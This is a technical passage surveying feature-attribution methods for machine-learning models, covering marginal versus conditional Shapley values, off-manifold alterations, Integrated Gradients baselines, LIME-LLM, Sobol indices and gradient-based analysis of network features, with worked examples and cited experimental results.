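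Altered inputs can fail to resemble the data even when only two features are related. Suppose x1 and x2 are standard Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.8. Among real inputs with x1 = 1, about 95% have an x2 between −0.4 and 2. If the explainer keeps x1 = 1 but takes x2 from a random data point, 37% of the altered inputs fall outside that range.

Training does not determine what a model does with inputs unlike the training data, because it only improves the model's outputs on that data. If two features are always equal in the data, f = x1 and g = x2 return the same output for every input in the data, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The function 10x1 − 9x2 also returns that output, and its gradient is (10, −9). Which of these functions a network learns can depend on its random starting weights, so retraining may change the explanation without changing the predictions on the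 data.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (*Predicting is not Understanding*, 2022) produced such models on purpose. They trained several networks of the same design to answer questions about images, with a penalty that pushed the networks' input gradients to be perpendicular to one another. Three of the networks gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data while relying on different parts of the images. Researchers have also changed how models behave on inputs that do not resemble the data, so that the models' explanations mislead.

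### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

For Shapley values, the problem comes down to the value function v(S). The marginal rule keeps the features in S at their values in x and draws the rest from the data, whatever the features in S are:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

The conditional rule draws the absent features only from cases that match the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

As Sarpong and Commey note, the two rules agree only when the features are independent.

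The model f = x1 ignores x2. With the two Gaussian features from above, however, x1 averages 0.8 when x2 = 1. At the input (1, 1), if only x2 is known, the conditional rule therefore gives 0.8, while the marginal rule gives 0.

| Features known | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders of adding the features gives scores of (1, 0) under the marginal rule and (0.6, 0.4) under the conditional rule. The conditional rule gives the unused feature credit because it carries information about the feature that the model uses. If the correlation were exactly 1, the conditional rule would give each feature 1/2, and the scores would not show which one appears in the formula.

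This does not contradict the dummy axiom, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Shapley's axioms apply to v, so the dummy axiom guarantees a score of zero only for a feature that has no effect on v. Although x2 has no effect on f, it changes the conditional v from 0 to 0.8.

The effect also appears in real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference from a US health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model to predict death within five years. The model never received body mass index, but when they added it to the list of features to be explained, the conditional rule gave it credit and lowered the other features' scores. The marginal rule gave it no credit.

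### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that only the marginal rule measures what an attribution is supposed to measure. They distinguish a person's real-world features from the numbers entered into the program. Income and debt may influence each other in the world, but the program computes its output from whatever numbers it receives, so setting one leaves the others unchanged. Averaging over the other inputs without conditioning on the one that was set gives the effect of that intervention, whereas conditioning mixes in the effects of related inputs.

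Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right method all along, and that researchers who tried to improve it were moving in the wrong direction.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, were among those researchers. They want v(S) to be the best guess at the prediction for somebody who knows only the features in S, and the conditional expectation is the guess that minimises the squared error. By this standard the marginal rule ignores information, and they warn that its results can be very wrong even for a linear model. For f = x1, somebody who learns that x2 = 1 and still expects an output of 0 has ignored the correlation between x1 and x2.

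Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object on more practical grounds in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, arguing that hybrids are a poor way to test the model. They generated data with 20 features. In normal cases, all 20 were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In outliers, which made up 1% of the data, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five the highest scores. Their outlier detector was 100% accurate, but the marginal explanations failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations failed far less often.

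This happened because combining features from two data points often broke the pattern that all 20 features should follow. The hybrids were therefore outliers themselves, and the detector correctly flagged them even when they contained none of the five unusual readings. The marginal scores accurately described the detector's response to these hybrids, but did little to explain why the original case was unusual.

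Frye and colleagues also show that if a model's output equals the true probability of the label, the conditional rule makes v(S) the probability of the label given the features in S. Each feature then gets credit for how well it predicts the label. They checked this on survey data about drug use with ten yes-or-no features. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and computed Shapley values from the models' accuracies. Averaged over the data, the results agreed with the conditional scores of the original model.

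Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the use, and they give an example for each side. For the marginal rule, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. They then set up to ten of each applicant's features to their average values, one at a time, in the order of their scores. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is weak evidence for the marginal rule, because its ranking was almost certain to do better. In a linear model, feature i has the marginal score βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is its weight and μᵢ its mean, which is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the feature moves to its mean.

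Their other example used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they also gave credit to genes the lasso had left out. When the researchers fitted an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, the marginal scores also reflected the correlations better. So someone who wants to learn about the data can sometimes change the model instead of the explanation.

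Under either rule, the main thing to know is whether the relations between features will hold when the explanation is used. If an applicant pays off a debt without a change in income, debt and income no longer follow their usual relation, and the marginal rule describes how the model would respond. If two temperature sensors always give readings that move together, it makes no practical difference which one the model reads until one sensor fails.

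Another option is to use causal relations between the real-world features. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes a version by Heskes and colleagues that does this. In the Gaussian example, if x1 causes x2, setting x2 to 1 leaves x1 unchanged, and the scores for f = x1 are (1, 0). If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 raises x1 to 0.8 on average, and the scores are (0.6, 0.4). The scores therefore depend on the direction of cause even when the model and data are the same, and the user has to supply that direction.

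When two features are almost the same, it may be best to treat them as one. Aas and colleagues propose adding the scores of dependent features and explaining the prediction by group. For f = x1, the group containing both features scores 1 under either rule.

### When the model of the data is wrong

The conditional rule requires the explainer to know how the features depend on each other. With continuous features, no data point is likely to match the known values exactly, so the explainer must estimate the distribution of the absent features. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 but the estimate is 0.5. The conditional value of knowing x2 then falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the scores for f = x1 change from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.75, 0.25). These still sum to 1, so a completeness check does not detect the error. Querying the model more often does not correct it either, because the error is in the estimated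 distribution of the data.

Conditional scores also depend on the type of distribution assumed. Let x1 be a standard Gaussian feature and let x2 = x1² − 1. The two features are uncorrelated, but x2 determines the size of x1, though not its sign. For the model f = x1² at x1 = 2, the output is 4 and the average output is 1. Either feature alone determines the output, so the correct conditional scores are (1.5, 1.5). If we fit a joint Gaussian distribution instead, the zero correlation makes the features independent under that distribution, and the scores become (3, 0), the same as the marginal scores.

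Chen and colleagues list several estimators, including a fitted Gaussian distribution, a more flexible version called a Gaussian copula, and methods that reuse the observed data. Frye and colleagues offer two based on neural networks. The first learns to generate the absent features from the known ones. The second learns v(S) directly, by training on masked inputs to predict the model's output. They found the second more accurate and stable but less flexible.

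*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) tested many such methods on real datasets and in simulations with varying dependence and sample sizes. Methods that assume a particular distribution gave the most accurate scores when the assumption was correct or nearly correct. When the distribution was unknown, as it is for most real data, the best choices were a generative method or a regression of the same form as the model being explained. An outsider who sees only the model's outputs may not know its form, which makes the regression hard to choose.

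TreeSHAP does not avoid the problem, although its original version uses the number of training examples in each branch. Aas and colleagues found that it accounts for some dependence between features but can still be highly inaccurate. On the drug data, Frye and colleagues found that its scores roughly followed the marginal scores but gave extra credit to the most predictive feature, because trees tend to split on that feature first.

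### Discarding the unrealistic hybrids

Taufiq and colleagues try to combine the two rules. Their method, ManifoldShap, creates the same hybrids as the marginal rule but keeps only those in a region Z that the user regards as realistic:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | the hybrid lies in Z ].

The region Z may be, for example, the smallest one that contains 99.9% of the data. In practice, a classifier labels each hybrid as realistic or unrealistic, and the explainer averages the model's outputs on the realistic ones. If two models differ by at most δ inside Z, their value functions also differ by at most δ, however much the models differ elsewhere. Their Shapley values therefore differ by at most 2δ for each feature, as with the stand-ins for closed models.

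The choice of Z affects the scores. For f = x1 at (1, 1), again with a correlation of 0.8, let Z contain all inputs whose two features differ by at most c.

| Region Z | Share of real data in Z | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 89% | (0.64, 0.36) |
| c = 2 | 99.8% | (0.86, 0.14) |
| Everything | 100% | (1, 0) |

As the region widens, the scores move from nearly the conditional answer towards the marginal one. Taufiq and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a smaller region protects better against the model's strange behaviour off the data manifold, but the scores reflect the causal effects of the model's inputs less accurately.

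They measured both effects on 500 inputs, using the model f = x1 and a correlation of 0.85 between x1 and the unused feature, x2. The marginal rule never ranked x2 first, while ManifoldShap did so for 4% of the inputs and the conditional rule for more than 30%. They then added 5x2 to the model's output outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data. After this change, the marginal rule ranked x2 first for more than half of the inputs, and ManifoldShap for about 10%. The researchers count these rankings as errors because they use the unaltered model's scores as the reference. For a user who cares about rare inputs, however, the change in the marginal rule's ranking would be a correct warning.

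### What valid queries can guarantee

A theorem describes more generally what an explainer gains by staying within realistic inputs. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic. The classifiers' inputs must follow strict rules. Each connection uses one protocol, certain flags are zero unless that protocol is TCP, and the mean packet size lies between the smallest and the largest. Random alterations easily break these rules, and so does a straight line from a TCP connection to a UDP connection, because its midpoint is half of each.

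An input is valid if it obeys all the declared rules. The theorem applies when the same explanation procedure is run on two models with the same starting input and random numbers. Each query, the stopping point and the result must depend only on the starting input, the random numbers and the replies so far. If the two models give the same replies to all valid queries, and the procedure makes only valid queries to the first model, then it produces exactly the same explanation for both.

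The proof follows the queries in order. The first query is the same for both models because no reply has yet distinguished them. That query is valid, so both models give the same reply, which makes the second query the same too, and so on to the last. The paper also gives a converse. If the explanation depends on the reply to a single invalid query, changing that reply changes the explanation, even though all replies to valid queries stay the same. The result also applies to tests of explanations when those tests query the model.

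If the procedure reads gradients, the two models must have equal gradients at valid inputs as well as equal outputs. For example, the models f = x1 and g = x2 have equal outputs on every input with x1 = x2, but a gradient method that queries only those inputs still distinguishes them because their gradients differ. The theorem also does not guarantee that the explanation is any good, since a procedure that ignores the model altogether would satisfy it. An input can also obey every rule and still be so unusual that training has not determined the model's response to it.

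The researchers adapted four methods to these rules and tested them on four datasets with three kinds of classifier. Ordinary LIME gave the same top features in every run for six of the 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. In those six, the adapted version had an average overlap of only 0.575 between runs. So LIME's repeatability depended on how it chose its altered inputs and was weak evidence that its explanations were right. The adapted version changes both the sampling and the repair of invalid inputs, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

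Not every adapted method meets the theorem's condition. The adapted versions of LIME and KernelSHAP repair each altered input according to the implemented rules. The adapted IG starts from a real training example near the decision threshold, but some points on the path from that example to the input may still be invalid.

### Gradients that lie along the data

Gradients measure change in some directions that lead off the data manifold. When x1 and x2 are always equal, the data lie on a diagonal line, and only the component of the gradient along that line describes changes that can occur in real data. This component is (1/2, 1/2) for f = x1, for g = x2 and for 10x1 − 9x2. It also equals the conditional Shapley values at (1, 1) when the correlation is 1.

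*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) connects the gradient's off-manifold component to robustness. The paper considers very small Gaussian noise added to an input, and compares the squared change in output from the off-manifold part of the noise with the squared change from all of it. In the limit of small noise, the ratio equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold, which follows from the linear approximation.

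Suppose the data lie on the line x1 = x2. The share of the gradient's squared length that is perpendicular to this line is 1/2 for f = x1, 99.7% for 10x1 − 9x2 and zero for (x1 + x2)/2, although all three functions give the same outputs on the data. In general, a gradient lies along the data manifold exactly when small changes perpendicular to the manifold have no effect on the output to first order. An explainer can test this using outputs alone, but needs an estimate of which directions lie along the manifold.

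Srinivas and colleagues estimated those directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and tested the noise sensitivity of classifiers trained on small photographs. Ordinary classifiers were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it. Robustness training first reduced the off-manifold sensitivity, with little change along the manifold. Stronger robustness training also reduced sensitivity along the manifold, and accuracy fell steeply.

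The gradients looked most meaningful between these extremes. The researchers measured this by comparing them with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that can indicate which changes would make an image more typical of the data. The similarity rose with robustness up to a moderate level, then declined. The researchers could not prove why robustness training has this effect, and they used the diffusion model only as a stand-in for the ideal classifier they wanted to compare with.

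The clarity of a gradient map therefore depends partly on the model. Training a classifier for moderate robustness can make its gradients easier to interpret, but someone who has to explain a finished model doesn't have that option. SmoothGrad may produce a clearer map, but the map describes a smoothed model, which may be more robust off the manifold than the original model that makes the decisions.

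### Do curved paths help Integrated Gradients?

Several recent methods try to keep IG on the manifold by replacing its straight line with a curved path through images from a generative model. Their papers report better scores than IG with a black baseline. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, observe that these methods change the baseline as well as the path, and they separate the two. Any path from a baseline x0 to the input x1 can take the form

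γ(t) = (1 − t) · x0 + t · x1 + ξ(t), with ξ(0) = ξ(1) = 0.

In this formula, x0 and x1 are whole images. The first two terms give the straight line, and ξ is the path's deviation from it.

Completeness means that the scores sum to f(x1) − f(x0) for every path from x0 to x1, so bending the path can only move credit between features. Even that requires the model to have interactions between features. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own start and end values. Changing the baseline, by contrast, changes the total.

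Bending the path can even give credit to a feature that has the same value at both ends. In the product example x1 · x2², again with single features, the straight line from the baseline (0, 1) to the input (1, 1) gives x1 all the credit, as before. A bent path could instead lower x2 to 0, then raise x1 to 1, and finally raise x2 back to 1. The output changes only in the last step, so x2 gets all the credit.

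One approach that Kavak and Wachinger examine uses optimal transport, which pairs baselines with images so that the total squared distance between them is as small as possible. They show that exact optimal transport produces straight lines, so the method amounts to IG with a baseline chosen separately for each image. Any curvature in practice comes from approximating the optimal transport.

Their experiments compared 15 methods on three image datasets: ImageNet (1,000 images), pets (1,480) and flowers (1,020). They used two classifiers, a convolutional network and a transformer, and nine metrics. Five metrics tested faithfulness by altering pixels. Three checked whether the highest-scoring pixels lay on the object, and one checked whether the map changed when the method explained a different class. The flower images had no object outlines, so the three location metrics could not be used on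 them, which left 48 combinations of dataset, classifier and metric.

The researchers tested two generative methods, one built on a flow model and the other on a diffusion model, by changing them step by step. They first straightened the path but kept the baseline that the generator had produced for each image, then shuffled those baselines among the images. Separately, they replaced the whole generative procedure with a straight line from one image of random Gaussian noise, with its values limited to the valid pixel range. The table shows in how many of the 48 combinations each change significantly improved the scores, made no detectable difference, or worsened them.

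| Change | Flow model: better / no difference / worse | Diffusion model: better / no difference / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Straighten the generated path | 10 / 25 / 13 | 33 / 12 / 3 |
| Then shuffle the baselines | 16 / 28 / 4 | 17 / 28 / 3 |
| Use one random baseline instead of the generator | 23 / 20 / 5 | 40 / 8 / 0 |

The evidence against the diffusion path is strong. For the flow model, straightening the path worsened results slightly more often than it improved them, so we can conclude only that the curve brought no consistent gain. Matching a baseline to each image did not help with either generator.

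Averaging over 16 random baselines worked best, ranking first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two. The next table gives average results for four metrics. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so a lower remaining probability is better, while insertion adds them first, so a higher probability is better. Faithfulness correlation compares the scores of random sets of pixels with the drop in output when those pixels are replaced. Class similarity compares the map with the map for another class.

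| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Class similarity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.612 |
| IG, baselines from the dataset | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.056 | 0.478 |
| Flow-model path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 | 0.585 |
| Diffusion-model path | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 0.613 |
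| One random baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.527 |
| 16 bent paths from one random baseline | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.078 | 0.545 |
| 16 random baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.400 |

The last row uses 16 times as many gradients as a single path, so part of its lead over the generative methods comes from extra computation. A fairer comparison is between single paths, where one random baseline matches or beats the generators on these four metrics. The last two rows can also be compared fairly because they use the same amount of computation. Of these two, the method that averages over baselines was significantly better in 40 of the 48 combinations and worse in one.

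A random baseline differs from the image at almost every pixel, so dark pixels can receive credit, unlike with a black baseline. The drawback is that the scores then divide up a less familiar quantity, the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output for noise.

The result also weakens the case for making altered inputs realistic, since the best scores came from mixtures of a photograph and random noise, which are not realistic photographs. However, the faithfulness metrics also create unrealistic images, by replacing pixels with an average colour, so they may not reward a method for staying on the manifold. Kavak and Wachinger limit their conclusion to flow and diffusion methods that work on pixels. They did not test methods that follow curved paths in an autoencoder's compressed space, and they think generative models may still help produce meaningful alternative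 images.

### Rewriting text instead of deleting words

Realistic alterations have had better results in text. LIME normally deletes words, so "The movie was bad" may become "movie bad", which is unlike the sentences the classifier was trained on. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps. Each mask determines which words must stay unchanged, and the language model writes one fluent sentence around them. The usual weighted regression then links the masks to the classifier's outputs.

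The method uses only 20 rewritten sentences per explanation. The language model writes half of them to preserve the predicted label and the other half to change it, so that some fall on the other side of the decision boundary.

Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 short texts, 50 each of film reviews, hateful or offensive posts, and ungrammatical sentences. The classifiers were versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. People had marked the words that justified each label. The table gives each method's score for ranking marked words above unmarked ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

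| Method | Reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrases) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

The improvement over LIME is largest for ungrammatical sentences, probably because deleting words from them usually leaves them ungrammatical. It is then hard to tell from the classifier's output where the error was. Replacing words with fluent alternatives can correct the error.

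LLiMe, which also uses a language model but lets it paraphrase freely, did worse than ordinary LIME on the reviews, so fluency alone was not enough. A free paraphrase changes the vocabulary, grammar and tone together, so the regression cannot separate their effects on the output. LIME-LLM avoids much of this problem by keeping the unmasked words fixed.

Its advantage over IG is less consistent. On a second measure, which gives more weight to precision among the top-ranked words, IG scored higher on reviews (0.483 against 0.425) and slightly higher on hateful posts. With GPT-4.1 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method's score on the first measure fell to 0.578 on reviews and 0.550 on posts, both below IG's.

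Agreement with people is also a test of plausibility, and the language model may have influenced the result. The method is more likely to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and it gives the language model a target label. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect how the language model weighs words, regardless of how the classifier does. A better test would use a classifier known to rely on an unusual feature, like the digit network that used the grey square in the corner.

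Rewriting changes the comparison as well as the realism of the inputs. When "great" replaces "terrible", the score measures the effect of "terrible" compared with its opposite, whereas deletion compares the word with its absence. LIME-LLM makes both changes at once, much as the generative versions of IG did, and its experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from each.

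## What can be recovered about the model as a whole?

An attribution explains one prediction. A regulator may instead want to know how much debt matters across all applicants, and whether its effect depends on income. An explainer can answer such questions by querying the model on many inputs and summarising the results, but the answers hold only for the population those inputs came from. For example, a feature that hardly matters among salaried applicants may decide most cases among the self-employed.

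### How much of the variation comes from each feature?

Sobol indices divide the variance of the model's output over a population among the features and their combinations. They need outputs only, so they also work for decision trees. The total index of feature i is the share of the variance that remains, on average, once all the other features are fixed:

Sᵢ = E[ Var( f(X) | all features except i ) ] / Var( f(X) ).

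To estimate the numerator, the explainer draws a random input, queries the model, redraws feature i alone and queries again. The numerator is half the mean squared difference between the two outputs. Doing this for all d features with N random inputs takes N(d + 1) queries.

Suppose both features of the product example x1 · x2² are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The average output for each value of x1 accounts for 24% of the variance, and the average output for each value of x2 accounts for 57%. The remaining 19% comes from the interaction between the two features. Both total indices include this 19%, so they sum to more than 1 (0.43 for x1 and 0.76 for x2).

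For the saturating example min(1, x1 + x2), each feature's own share of the variance is 40%, their joint share is 20%, and each total index is 0.6. The gradient at (1, 1) was zero for both features, so these population-level indices reveal a dependence that the local gradient missed. But the indices cannot distinguish a model in which both features are necessary from one in which either is sufficient. The two examples have nearly equal joint shares because variance depends on the size of an interaction, not its sign.

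The division also assumes that the features are independent. If x1 and x2 always have the same value, fixing one fixes the other, so both total indices of x1 + x2 are zero even though the output depends only on these two features.

### Bounds from gradients

With 1,000 features and 1,000 random inputs, the total indices take about a million queries. An explainer who has gradients can instead compute one gradient at each of the 1,000 inputs and use the inequality

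Sᵢ ≤ Cᵢ · E[ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² ] / Var( f(X) ).

The constant Cᵢ depends only on the distribution of feature i. It is 1/π² for a feature uniform on [0, 1] and 1 for a standard Gaussian feature. The features must again be independent, and the model must be smooth enough for its gradients to account for the changes in its output. For a decision tree, the formula would wrongly bound all the indices by zero.

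*On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) proves a more general version. The proof fixes every feature except i, leaving a function of one variable. A Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of this function by Cᵢ times its mean squared slope, because an output cannot vary much without a slope somewhere. Averaging over the fixed features and dividing by the total variance gives the bound.

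For the product example, the mean squared slopes are 1/5 and 4/9, which give bounds of 0.52 and 1.16. The first bound is reasonably close to the true index of 0.43, but the second is useless because no index can exceed 1. The more general version weights each squared slope by its position. With the weight x(1 − x), which is smaller near the ends of the range, the constant is 1/2 and the bounds become 0.43 and 0.86. The first bound is now exact, and the second is informative because it is below 1.

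*Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) calls screening with such bounds "low-cost". The explainer can ignore a feature if its bound is near zero, but a feature with a high bound may also be unimportant. The bound also depends on the feature's scale. For the sum of two independent standard Gaussian features, both bounds equal the true index of 1/2. If the model received each feature as a percentile instead, the indices would stay the same but the bounds would be infinite, because the slope grows without limit towards the lowest and highest percentiles. *Integral equalities and inequalities* (2019) warns that the corresponding bounds for interactions, which use second derivatives, can be especially loose.

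### Curves for single features

An index measures how much a feature matters but not whether the output rises or falls with it. A partial dependence curve shows the average output when the explainer sets feature i to a value z in every input of a dataset and leaves the other features unchanged. For the product example with independent features, the curves are z/3 for x1 and z²/2 for x2.

Setting a feature to z regardless of the others creates the same hybrids as the marginal value function. If x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, the curve for x1 is still z/3, although nearly all the inputs used to compute it are impossible. Accumulated local effects avoid most of this problem. The explainer divides the range of a feature into short intervals, takes the data points in each interval, and moves only that feature from one end of the interval to the other. It averages the change in output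 within each interval, then adds up these averages from the lowest interval to form the curve. With x1 = x2, the curves are z³/3 and 2z³/3. They sum to z³, the model's output on the real data, and have the same 1 : 2 ratio as the Integrated Gradients attributions.

Both kinds of curve can hide effects that cancel. With independent uniform features, both kinds are flat for the model (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2), because raising x1 increases the output for half the population and decreases it for the other half. Each feature still has a total index of 1, so a flat curve with a high total index is a sign of interaction.

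### Directions that matter

A model with thousands of features may depend on only a few combinations of them. To find these combinations, the explainer multiplies each input gradient by itself as an outer product and averages over the population:

A = E[ ∇f(X) ∇f(X)ᵀ ].

A is a d × d table whose entry (i, j) is the mean of ∂f/∂xᵢ · ∂f/∂xⱼ. Its diagonal contains the mean squared slopes from the Sobol bounds. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) treats these values as a measure of each feature's importance. The other entries show whether the slopes for two features tend to be large together, and whether they then have the same sign or opposite signs.

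For any direction z of length 1, zᵀAz is the mean squared slope of the model in that direction. If it is zero, the output does not change along z anywhere in the population. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) explain in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* why A identifies the combinations of features that the model depends on: a smooth function depends on only r combinations exactly when all its gradients lie in one r-dimensional subspace. The eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues are the directions with the greatest mean squared slope, and those with eigenvalue zero are directions that the model ignores. The eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span what researchers call an active subspace.

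The lender's approval probability has the gradient p(1 − p) · (3, −2), so A is a multiple of

| | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 9 | −6 |
| Debt | −6 | 4 |

The eigenvectors are (3, −2) and (2, 3). The second has eigenvalue zero, so raising income by 2 and debt by 3 leaves every applicant's probability unchanged. From the diagonal alone, we could have inferred only that both features matter.

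Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. For the product example with uniform features, they are 0.60 and 0.04, so one direction, about (0.53, 0.85), accounts for 93% of the total mean squared slope. The error from ignoring the other direction depends on the population. If the features are independent standard Gaussians, the Poincaré inequality guarantees that replacing the model by its average over the ignored directions causes a mean squared error no larger than the sum of their eigenvalues.

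A large eigenvalue does not guarantee that a direction is important. Tansley and colleagues give the function cos(n²x1)/n + x2. With n = 10, it never differs from x2 by more than 0.1. If both features are uniform between −π and π, x1 accounts for about 0.15% of the variance, but its mean squared slope is 50, compared with 1 for x2. Averaging over the population doesn't help, because squared slopes cannot cancel. Using SmoothGrad's gradients in the outer product can reduce the problem.

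### Does the gradient matrix reveal a network's first layer?

Input gradients do not in general determine a network's weights, but trained networks may be regular enough for an explainer to guess some of those weights. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022; a version appeared in *Science* in 2024) proposed such a regularity, called the neural feature ansatz. Let W be the weights of the first layer. The table WᵀW shows which input directions that layer amplifies. The hypothesis is that after training WᵀW is proportional to A, or in later versions to a power of A.

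Part of the connection follows from the chain rule. If a network first multiplies its input by W, then ∇f(x) = Wᵀv(x), where v(x) is the gradient with respect to Wx. Hence A = WᵀVW, where V is the average of v(x)v(x)ᵀ. The slope is therefore zero in any direction that the first layer discards. The hypothesis adds that V does not greatly distort the directions that the first layer keeps, and this depends on training.

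Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tasks with tabular data. They compared each layer's weight table with the gradient matrix for that layer's own input, and the median correlations were above 0.85. For four tasks with photographs of faces, such as recognising a smile, the first-layer correlations were between 0.970 and 0.998. In the tabular experiments, they started the first layer's weights close to zero, which reduces the influence of the random initial values and favours a close match.

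The matrix also exposed a shortcut in a network that detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy. The matrix's diagonal highlighted the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points. This test uses only the network's outputs, so the finding about the eyes doesn't depend on the hypothesis about weights.

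Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), which uses the square root of A, notes that the match is usually close but imperfect and varies with the initial weights, architecture, data and training procedure. Tansley and colleagues proved that the right power is 1/L for networks with L purely linear layers. The proof assumes an idealised form of gradient descent and initial weights that are balanced between layers. With weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, the result eventually holds even if the initial weights are not balanced.

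They also found a counterexample with ReLUs, the function max(x1, 0) + max(x2, 0). One network for this function has two hidden units, one per feature, so WᵀW has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. If the four sign combinations of the inputs are equally common, A has 1/2 on its diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere, and no power of it is proportional to WᵀW. But adding a third hidden unit that computes max(x1 + x2, 0), with an output weight of zero, makes WᵀW exactly proportional to A. Both networks compute the same function, so no explainer could tell them apart from outputs and gradients.

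Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replaced the hypothesis with a relation they proved. When training with weight decay has converged, the effect of the decay on each weight exactly cancels that of the training loss. This makes WᵀW equal, up to a known factor, to a sum over the training examples of the loss gradient times the layer's input. In networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, this sum generally matched the weights better than A did. They also proved that the original hypothesis fails in some settings they constructed. For the first layer, an explainer could compute the sum from input gradients, but only with the training data, its labels, the loss and the strength of the decay, which few outsiders have.

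### Interactions up to a chosen order

Ordinary Shapley values recover a whole model if it is additive, meaning a sum of separate functions of single features. With a fixed baseline, each feature's score then depends only on that feature's value, so plotting the scores for many inputs against the value gives the feature's function, up to a constant. If the feature interacts with others, inputs with the same value can get different scores, and the points no longer lie on a single curve. In the product example with the baseline (0, 0), x1 has the score x1 · x2²/2, which also depends on x2.

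Higher-order Shapley values also score pairs, triples and larger groups of features, up to a chosen order. Bordt and von Luxburg showed in 2023 that these values recover additive models with interactions up to that order. The reason is clear when the value function is written in the form PolySHAP uses, as a sum of products of switches. If no more than two features interact at a time, the sum has no products of three or more switches, so the scores for single features and pairs can represent the whole function. In the product example, the pair gets x1 · x2² and the single features get zero.

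Scores for pairs also distinguish the two running examples, which ordinary Shapley values could not. At (1, 1), the pair gets +1 in the product example and −1 in the saturating one. The negative score shows that the features duplicate each other's effect.

If the chosen order is too low, the scores for smaller groups include the effects of larger interactions. For x1 · x2 · x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the second-order Shapley–Taylor index, a common variant, gives each pair 1/3, although no pair has any effect while the third feature is zero. The explainer can detect this by adding up the scores for each mask and comparing the total with the model's output, because a formula with no term for the triple predicts the wrong outputs on some masks. Higher orders quickly require more computation, because 1,000 features have 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

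### Finding a few interactions among many

If only a few interactions matter, an explainer can find them without testing every candidate. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, do this for the masked versions of one input. What they recover is therefore a model's behaviour on all 2^d masks of a particular prompt, and not on other prompts. They write the value function as

v(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|,

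where the sum runs over all sets T of features and |S ∩ T| is the number of features that S and T have in common. F(T) is large when the features in T have a joint effect. In the product example, the pair's coefficient is 1/4, and in the saturating example it is −1/4. The other coefficients, apart from the constant, are the same in both.

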